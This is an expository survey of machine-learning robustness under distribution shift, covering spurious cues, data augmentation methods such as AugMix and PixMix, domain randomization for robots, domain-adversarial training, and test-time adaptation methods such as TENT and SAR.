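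This narrows the earlier finding about simplicity bias. A network's answers can depend entirely on a simple cue while its features still represent a more complex one. Similarly, Mummadi and colleagues considerably increased both shape bias and robustness to corruption by adjusting only a small set of parameters that rescale a network's features.

Retraining the last layer takes far less computation than group DRO, but *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) stresses that the method needs balanced data. Retraining the last layer also cannot add features that the network never learned.

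### When nobody has labelled the groups

Some methods that appear to work without group labels use them to choose their settings. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong. Its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%, with settings chosen using group labels. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran it without those labels in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* and got 71.2%, barely above the 69.1% of ordinary training.

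MARLA starts from an ordinarily trained network and a held-out fifth of the training data. It gives more weight to examples whose labels the network gave a low probability, and finds the few directions in feature space along which these examples vary most. It then adjusts the last layer along those directions only. Without group labels, MARLA reached 90.1% on Waterbirds. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. The method can go wrong if examples have low probabilities because they are mislabeled, and it can't help with a group that is missing from the held-out data.

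Kumar used the blur test instead, treating images whose prediction changed as a separate group and retraining with the groups balanced. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were true exceptions, but worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. These results come from one run on one dataset.

Another approach is to change the cue itself. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) used an image generator to give each bird four new backgrounds, trained a network to produce similar features for all versions of the same bird, and finished with group DRO. The resulting network scored 92.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as last-layer retraining (92.3% in the paper's comparison), but its advantage was larger on MetaShift, another test of misleading contexts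 (81.7% against 72.8%). The method still needs group labels, and someone has to know that the background is the problem.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared remedies under harsher conditions, with little data and very few exceptions even in the validation set used to choose settings. This scarcity made choosing settings unreliable. If a validation set has 20 images from a rare group and a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is about 9 points, too large to separate a good setting from a mediocre one. Software for finding the groups automatically also performed poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. The most consistent method, which Bender had helped to develop, trains on images edited to break the misleading link.

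### Misleading cues in multimodal models

General-purpose models that answer questions about images learn from such varied data that nobody can list their misleading cues in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, 2025) looked for these cues by collecting 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing tests. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out errors that a misleading cue seemed to have caused. For example, a model might say that it is raining because someone in a sunny street is holding an umbrella.

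For each remaining question, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 original questions, each with a different cue, and 1,240 generated images that contain the cues. The table shows some of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
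|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original questions. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%. This is partly because the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, which disadvantages GPT-4o and any model that makes similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test of models such as o3 that played no part in the selection. o3 scored 35 points lower on them than on ordinary questions, though part of that gap may come from a difference in how hard the questions are. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

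Telling GPT-4o to look for misleading cues before answering raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only two points. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on generated images for some of the cues. Its accuracy on about 25 questions with cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. They suggest that the model had been using the shortcuts to get some ordinary questions right.

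## Can training on deliberately varied data prepare a model for new conditions?

Training on deliberately varied data prepares a model well for conditions that resemble the variation, and much less well for others. Image classifiers trained on noisy, distorted or blended photographs become far more accurate on corrupted images, usually with little loss on clean ones, but the same training barely helps them recognise shops in another country. In robotics, varying a simulator's settings can let a controller trained there work on a real machine, but varying them too widely makes the controller slow and cautious.

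The common idea is to widen the training distribution P until the target distribution Q looks like one more sample from it. Developers choose a set T of transformations, such as adding noise or rotating, and minimise the average loss over examples and transformations together:

minimise over θ: E [ L(θ; t(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P and t drawn from T

The label y stays the same, so a transformation must not change what the image shows. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down, for instance, makes it a 9. Adversarial training has a similar objective, but it uses the worst allowed change to each image instead of averaging over random changes.

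### Adding noise

The simplest transformation adds a random number to every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on one distortion did poorly on others, which made noise training look unpromising. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on batches that were half clean and half noisy, and tuning the strength of the noise. They point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise.

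They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, a generator that learns to raise the classifier's loss as much as it can while the classifier trains on the results. The generator can't tailor its noise to a particular image, because it draws every pixel's noise independently from the same distribution. Even so, the learned noise made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify images at less than half the size that Gaussian noise needed. The classifier also trained on noise from earlier versions of the generator. Without that earlier noise, its accuracy on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of 15 simulated corruptions, fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

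| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without its noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise (correlated between neighbouring pixels) and repainted images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The last column is the fairer test of noise training because it leaves out the three of the 15 corruptions that are themselves noise. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the whole benchmark but by 4.8 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions. The smaller gain is still substantial for such a simple method.

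### AugMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced, uses everyday image operations such as rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. Applying many of these in a row gives variety but soon makes a picture unrecognisable. AugMix instead blends several lightly altered copies:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, and run the original image through each.
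2. Draw three random weights that sum to 1, and average the three results with those weights.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of the average.

If the three chains have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original image's share is m = 0.4, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. The object stays recognisable because some of the original usually remains.

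AugMix also adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for answering differently on the original and on two such blends of it. If the three sets of predicted probabilities are p₀, p₁ and p₂, and M is their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ( KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ) / 3

Here KL(p‖M) is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over the categories, a measure of how far p is from M. Suppose there are two categories and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.6 on one blend and 0.3 on the other. The average, M, gives "dog" 0.6. The three KL terms are about 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the penalty is their mean, about 0.137. It would be zero if all three predictions were the same.

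An experiment on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, measured what each part of AugMix contributes. Ordinary training had an error rate of 26.9%. Using a single random chain per image lowered it to 17.0%, blending chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the images, before the consistency loss was added. On ImageNet, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4% and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

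To keep the test fair, the AugMix team left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness. But Rusak and colleagues noted that one operation AugMix uses, reducing the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression, which ImageNet-C contains.

### DeepAugment and PixMix

Two later methods use more varied changes than rotations and shifts. DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, passes each photograph through a network that normally compresses or enlarges images, but damages the network by, for example, setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with distortions that nobody designed individually. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on both the distorted and the clean photographs. Accuracy on clean images from the 200 ImageNet categories they tested was 92.5%, compared with 92.1%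 for ordinary training.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training photographs with pictures that have intricate structure. The pictures are 14,230 fractals collected from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. Each photograph goes through up to four rounds of mixing, and each round adds or multiplies in either an altered copy of the photograph or one of the pictures. The photograph keeps its original label.

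A ResNet-50 trained with PixMix had a clean error of 22.6%, against 23.9% for ordinary training, and a mean corruption error of 65.8%, against 78.2%. AugMix had a mean corruption error of 71.0% in the same comparison, but it was run without its consistency loss, which needs at least three times as much memory. PixMix also roughly halved calibration error on ImageNet-C, so the network's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

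The choice of pictures affected the error, which on the CIFAR-100 version of the benchmark was 30.5% with the fractals and feature visualisations, 34.5% with 300,000 random photographs and 36.2% with computer-drawn squares, against 50.0% with ordinary training. Some of the fractals are copyrighted, so commercial use is doubtful. To avoid this problem, *MoireDB* (2025) proposes interference fringes generated from formulas as a replacement, because earlier formula-made pictures had been less effective.

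### Gains follow likeness

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether data augmentation makes a network robust in general or only to corruptions that resemble the training images. Leaving the test corruptions out of training does not settle this, because other operations can produce similar images. For example, averaging several shifted copies of a photograph closely resembles motion blur, so a network can be trained on something like motion blur even when motion blur is not one of the augmentations.

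Mintun and colleagues measured similarity by recording how much each transformation changed a trained network's internal features, averaged over 100 images. The distance from a training method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption to the nearest of 100,000 transformations sampled from the method. They used the nearest transformation instead of an average, which fits how networks learn, since a few similar examples can be enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

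They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so the nearer methods tended to do better. Brightness was an exception.

If the gains come from similarity between the training data and the test corruptions, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by their measure, and set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network was about equally accurate on both sets. The table shows each method's accuracy gain over ordinary training on each set, in percentage points.

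| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Repainted images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method gained less on the new corruptions. Robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new set was not simply harder. The gains were also uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by only about two on "inverse sparkles". Without two of the ten corruptions, the patch-noise network would have had an error of 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% from ordinary training.

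Similarity between the training images and the test corruptions does not fully explain the smaller gains on the new set, since training on repainted images also helped less there, although those images look unlike the corruptions in either set. Still, AugMix and DeepAugment, which vary images broadly, kept more than half of their gains, while adding noise in patches, a narrower kind of variation, lost nearly all of its gain. Broad variation makes it more likely that something in the training data resembles the new condition.

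PixMix did especially well on the new corruptions, lowering the error from 61.0% to 44.3%. This could mean it makes networks more robust in general, but the new set includes plasma noise and other computer-generated patterns. These may look more like fractals than like the blur and snow of ImageNet-C, so this resemblance could also explain some of the gain.

### From simulated damage to real photographs

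Taori and colleagues found that robustness to simulated corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set of ordinary photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed that this holds in general. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every kind of intervention that helped on the simulated corruptions in ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix worked best. Results on three other natural shifts were mixed.

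| Training of ResNet-50 | Drawings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | French shopfronts | Clothing seen from new angles, sizes and distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.1% | 43.3% | 55.1 |
| Repainted images | 41.5% | 40.7% | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 41.1% | 44.6% | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 42.2% | 40.9% | 56.3 |

The clothing column gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for pictures that may contain several items. The small gains there mostly matched gains on familiar clothing photographs. The shopfront training images came from North America, where the ordinary network scored 72.8%. Distorting or repainting these images does not make the shopfronts look French, and DeepAugment lowered accuracy on both North American and French shopfronts.

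Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have disagreed because training on transformed images helps when the transformations resemble the new conditions. Simulated blur resembles real blur, and repainting a photograph makes its textures more like those of a painting, so the training carries over to those conditions. ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet in which photographs people selected, and none of these transformations imitates that difference. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real photographs.

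### Learned and generated variation

When no simple formula describes the change that matters, a generative model may be able to learn it. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, assume a function G(x, δ) that takes a photograph x and produces the same scene under conditions δ, for instance with a dusting of snow or in a blizzard. They then train the classifier on the hardest conditions:

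minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ; G(x, δ), y) over all δ in Δ ]

If the model of variation is G(x, δ) = x + δ and δ must be small, this is ordinary adversarial training. For rotations or background colours, G can be a few lines of code. For weather, Robey and colleagues trained an image generator on unlabelled pictures. They reported gains of up to 30 points on parts of ImageNet-C, and found that a G learned on one dataset could help on another. The developer must know which conditions to prepare for and have pictures of them, so this is much easier than preparing for unknown conditions.

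*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) extends the approach to settings with no images from the target. In tasks such as finding tumours on slides, the generator learns how images differ between the training hospitals, and the classifier learns to ignore those differences. The classifier should then work better at a new hospital that differs from the known ones in similar ways, such as how strongly it stains tissue.

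Newer image generators can edit part of a photograph from a written description. Yadav and colleagues used one to make new backgrounds for Waterbirds. Software found the outline of the bird in each image, and the generator filled in everything else to match a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". With the extra images but without the step that teaches the network to give all versions of a bird similar features, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.6%, below the 91.6% that group DRO reached on the original images.

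On NICO++, another dataset with changing contexts, the full method (87.4%) did about as well as retraining only the last layer (87.3%), and both figures varied by almost four points between runs. Yadav and colleagues warn that their results depend on the quality and variety of the generated images.

### Domain randomization for robots

Training a robot by trial and error is slow and breaks hardware, so engineers often do it in a simulator. This produces a policy, a program that chooses the robot's next action from its sensor readings. The policy performs worse on the real machine because simulated friction, weight and motor delays are never quite right, and simulated pictures look artificial. This loss of performance is called the gap between simulation and reality.

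Domain randomization draws new simulator settings ξ for every practice run, from a distribution p(ξ) that the engineer chooses. The policy's parameters θ then maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards r over a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1:

maximise over θ: E over ξ from p(ξ) [ E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when the policy θ acts in a simulator with settings ξ ] ]

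This is the robot's version of averaging the loss over transformations. The hope is that reality behaves like one more draw of ξ.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, lights and camera positions. On real images, the network was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres, enough for a robot arm to pick objects out of clutter.

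OpenAI (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, also randomised the simulated physics when training a human-like robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. With this training, the real hand completed a median of 13 successive rotations before it dropped the block or got stuck, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without randomisation. Learning with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated practice instead of about three.

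Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult, so *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) automated it. Training begins with a single setting for each parameter. The program regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy does there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. The hand solved the cube in 6 of 10 attempts from scrambles that needed 15 face turns to undo, and in 2 of 10 from the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A separate algorithm worked out which turns to make, so these results measure only the hand's dexterity.

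By 2025, randomization had become routine for training robots to walk and took much less computation. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) needed 15 minutes and a single graphics card to train humanoid robots to walk. The training varied the robots' dynamics and the terrain, and included random pushes.

### The cost of too much variation

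A policy that must cope with every simulated world may not be very good in any of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot on a floor with friction μ can walk at up to 2μ metres per second and falls if it goes faster. Its reward is its speed, or zero if it falls, and the real floor has μ = 0.8, so the best speed is 1.6. A policy that has to choose one speed for all floors would learn the following:

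| Friction values in training | Best single speed | Outcome on the real floor (μ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 1.5 m/s | Nearly as fast as possible |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.2 m/s | Safe but slower |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | Safe but slower still |

Over the widest range, the policy still falls on the most slippery floors, because a speed safe on all of them would yield too little reward on the others.

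A policy that adjusts to the floor avoids much of this loss. If the robot could sense its grip and always walk at 2μ, its average speed over the widest range would be 1.2, whereas the best single speed earns an average reward of 0.625 because of the falls. OpenAI gave its robot hand's policy a memory so that it could infer from the first few movements how the block was behaving and adjust its actions. Memory can't help with a property that affects the robot only at the moment it fails.

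The main alternative is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator to match. This corresponds to the narrow range in the table. The policy is fast on the floor the engineers measured, but at 1.5 metres per second it would fall on a floor with a friction of 0.6. Engineers often combine the two methods by measuring what they can and randomising the rest over a small range.

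Another option is to improve the simulator or the policy with data from the real robot. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe that randomization often produces over-cautious policies that lack agility. They trained a policy in simulation to make a humanoid copy athletic human movements, then ran it on the real robot and recorded where the robot's motion differed from the simulation. They trained a second network to correct the simulated actions so that the simulator reproduced the robot's recorded motion. After further training in the corrected simulator, the robot followed the human movements more closely than with system identification or randomization.

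Real data were hard to collect because athletic movements overheat motors and damage robots, so the team learned corrections only for the ankle joints on the real machine. A correction learned from one robot's data may also fit that robot's quirks, and could need updating as the motors wear or when the engineers move the policy to another robot.

### What nobody thought to vary

Image classifiers and robots both fail when the real world changes in a way that the training data did not, as with the French shopfronts. In Tobin and colleagues' experiments, the detector coped with irrelevant objects on the real table only if the simulated tables had included such objects. Widening the ranges of a simulator's existing settings does not make up for a missing one. If a simulator has no parameter for a loose cable that tugs on a robot's arm, no range of friction or weight fully reproduces the cable's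 effect.

Broad variation can still help with some unplanned changes. The cube-solving hand had never trained with a rubber glove on or with two fingers tied together, but it could still perform most of its movements under these conditions, though less well. The glove alters friction and the fit of the fingers, which the training had varied in other ways, so this may be another case where the new condition resembled the training conditions. The hand's memory probably helped too.

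Developers can look for factors missing from their training data by holding some kinds of variation back for testing. Mintun and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C has only 15 corruptions and that several augmentation methods combine only about ten operations, so both cover very little of what can happen to a picture. They recommend treating transformations like any other data, with dissimilar sets for training, choosing settings and final testing. In robotics, He and colleagues did something similar by moving policies from one simulator to others with different physics before using the real machine. A failure in simulation does no physical damage, but the other simulators may leave out the same factors as the first.

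## Can a model adapt to new data without labels?

Unlabelled data from a new setting can restore much of the accuracy a model loses there, if the change affects all inputs in a similar way and the mix of classes stays about the same. Otherwise, adaptation can make the model worse, and some adapted models give every input the same label. Developers can adapt a model before release by training it on labelled data from one setting and unlabelled data from another (unsupervised domain adaptation), or during use by updating it on the inputs it receives (test-time adaptation).

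### A bound on the error in the new setting

The setting with labels is the source domain and the one without is the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for every classifier h in a class H, such as all networks of one design:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d + λ

(A further term allows for the limited number of unlabelled examples and shrinks as that number grows.)

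- The source error is the share of source examples that h gets wrong, which developers can measure.
- The divergence d compares how often two classifiers from H disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half of d is the largest such gap for any pair. Estimating it takes no labels.
- λ is the error of the best shared classifier, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in H can reach. Nobody can measure it without target labels.

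The proof compares h with the best shared classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, where they disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. If h's source error is 5%, ½d is 8 points and λ is 4%, its target error is at most 5 + 8 + 4 = 17%.

This improves on the total variation bound because d counts only the differences that classifiers in H can detect. But a large network can detect almost any difference, so for deep learning the bound is again usually too loose to guarantee much. λ is still useful for identifying cases where adaptation is hopeless. For example, if the target swaps the labels of cats and dogs, no classifier does well on both domains, and λ is 100%.

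### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, tried to shrink the divergence by learning features that look alike in both domains. Their method, DANN, trains three parts together. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, and a label predictor learns to classify source examples from them. A domain classifier uses the same features to guess which domain an input came from. The feature extractor learns to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier:

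feature extractor minimises: label loss − w · domain loss

domain classifier minimises: domain loss

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 during training. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passed from the domain classifier back to the feature extractor. "Adversarial" here means only that these two parts of the network are trained against each other. The method involves no attacks on the inputs and does not aim at adversarial robustness.

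The table gives accuracy on the target. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on target labels, which is roughly the best that adaptation could achieve.

| Source | Target | Source only | DANN | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The same digits over photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-drawn numbers | Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
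| House numbers (SVHN) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Computer-drawn traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25% when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers. House numbers vary far more than handwritten digits, so training on the digits was little help in recognizing them.

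### How alignment can match the wrong classes

Suppose half the patients at the source hospital are ill but only a tenth at the target hospital. If alignment gives the features exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patients at both. A classifier that is perfect at the source then flags 50% of patients at the target, where only 10% are ill, so it is wrong about at least 40% of patients there. The same network might have done much better before alignment.

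Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a general lower bound for two-class problems in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. With perfectly aligned features, source and target error add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target label proportions. In this example the bound is about 7%, much weaker than the 40% from the direct count, but a version of it also covers partly aligned features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a similar bound that aligning features while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ.

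Alignment can fail even when the class proportions are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are numbers from −1 to 0, and the upper half belongs to class 1. Target inputs run from 1 to 2, and the lower half belongs to class 1. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is right for both domains, so λ is zero. Shifting both ranges onto 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly, but class 1 is then the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier's source and target error rates therefore add up to 100%. The shift reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ to 100%, and a developer without target labels would not notice the rise.

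When Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on three digit datasets with different label proportions, target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory but does not prove that alignment caused the fall. Ganin and colleagues had also seen a slight fall in some of their experiments, but the fall was much larger without the domain classifier. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which ordinary training on the source alone beats alignment.

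Spurious cues cause a similar mismatch. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) used three of the four Waterbirds groups as the source and the rarest, waterbirds on land, as the target. Only landbirds appear on land in the source, so the easiest way to align the source and target is to treat the target images as landbirds. Even with perfect alignment and no source error, a model would label only about 22% of the target images correctly, because that is the share of source images that show waterbirds. DANN scored 35.8% on the target, compared with 48.4% without adaptation.

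### Adapting with several sources

Kim and colleagues' alternative does not align the domains. It looks for a classifier that works under many plausible relations between inputs and labels:

1. Train a network on all the source data and keep its features.
2. Fit a simple classifier to each source. If there is only one source, draw ten random samples from it and treat them as separate sources.
3. Label each target image with a weighted mixture of these classifiers' predictions. As in group DRO, give more weight to the ones on which the final model has the highest loss.
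4. Shift the target features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and train the final model on them.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SVHN to MNIST, 10 unlabelled images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 61.2% |
| New method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The Waterbirds and CelebA scores are hard to interpret because each target contains a single class. A model that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target, so the score can't show whether the model still recognises landbirds. The digit scores are better evidence, since their target contains all ten classes. Kim and colleagues also used a few labelled target images to choose the settings. Without those labels, the scores were 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA. All their experiments split one source at random, so they did not test the method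 with several real sources, such as different hospitals.

### Recomputing batch statistics

Test-time adaptation uses only the trained model and unlabelled test inputs. The simplest form changes batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each feature x to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps the μ and σ of the training data. Fog or noise shifts the features, so these values no longer match them, and later layers receive inputs on a different scale than in training.

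Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the batch normalization statistics from training with ones computed from the corrupted images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Training of ResNet-50 | No adaptation | 8 images at a time | At least 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
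| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |

For small batches, Schneider and colleagues anchored the estimate to the training data:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(new images)

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much the training statistics count. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training mean gets two thirds of the weight, and so does the training variance. When the training statistics were included, adapting to even a single image helped. Otherwise, the network needed about eight images to beat its unadapted version.

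The gains suggest that the network's features still carry the needed information on corrupted images and are only on the wrong scale. The method depends on a shift that all the images share. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, accuracy went only from 38.9% to 39.1%. Accuracy also did not improve on ImageNet-V2, and it stayed below 1% on ImageNet-A.

### TENT: minimising prediction entropy

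Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and trained the model on its own predictions. Their method, TENT, minimises the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

With two classes, a prediction of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and one of 60% to 40% has 0.67, so lower entropy means a more confident model. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because confident predictions are more often right, and because entropy rises with the severity of a corruption. TENT repeats these steps for each batch:

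1. Normalise the features with the batch's own mean and standard deviation.
2. Make the predictions and compute their average entropy.
3. Adjust the scale γ and shift β that the network applies to each normalised feature, in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

The adjustment takes effect from the next batch. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone and 14.3% with TENT.

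Like the simpler method, TENT did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-V2. When a model trained on handwritten digits was adapted to house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that also trained on the source data lowered it to 38.7%. Confidence is a poor signal for adaptation when most of the model's initial predictions are wrong.

### How adaptation goes wrong

A model that gives every image the same label with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, so this useless solution minimizes TENT's objective. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this collapse with a ResNet-50 on the strongest Gaussian noise in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. The size of the updates jumped and then fell almost to zero as the model settled on one class. The same model stayed stable on medium noise. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that the network's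 features also deteriorate badly during collapse.

Small batches give unreliable normalisation statistics, and batches with only one class give misleading ones. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 for striped animals and 1 for others. If one image in ten shows a zebra and the rest show animals without stripes, the average is 1.4 and a zebra's value is 3.6 above average. If a herd passes a camera trap and every image shows a zebra, the average is 5 and normalisation reduces each zebra's value to zero, which removes the evidence of stripes.

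Niu and colleagues found that networks adapt more stably under these conditions if they normalise each image separately, with group or layer normalisation. But the ResNet-50 that collapsed was one of these networks, so changing the normalisation does not always prevent collapse.

Errors can also build up over a long stream of inputs, because each update relies on predictions that earlier updates have influenced. If a model starts to label foxes as dogs, training on those labels makes it more confident in the mistake. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists error accumulation as a risk of entropy minimisation.

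### Filtering, resetting and anchoring

A method called EATA updates the model only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold and skips redundant ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, uses the same filter because high-entropy images often cause large, harmful updates. The filter can't catch confident mistakes, so SAR also minimises the highest entropy that any small change to the adjustable parameters could produce:

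minimise over θ: max H(x; θ + e) over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ

This has the form of adversarial training, but the worst-case change applies to the model's parameters instead of its input. It favours solutions where one bad update does little damage.

Resetting the model to its original parameters after every batch prevents errors from accumulating, but the model then can't benefit from earlier batches. SAR resets only when its running average of entropy becomes small enough to suggest collapse. Anchoring keeps the model near its starting point. Schneider and colleagues did this by mixing in the training statistics. *Adapt in the Wild* adds penalties on the features, using stored typical features.

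### Monitoring an adapted model

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for adapted models that needs no labels from the new data. It goes off when a lower bound on the model's average error in use exceeds an upper bound on its original error plus a tolerance, such as 5 points.

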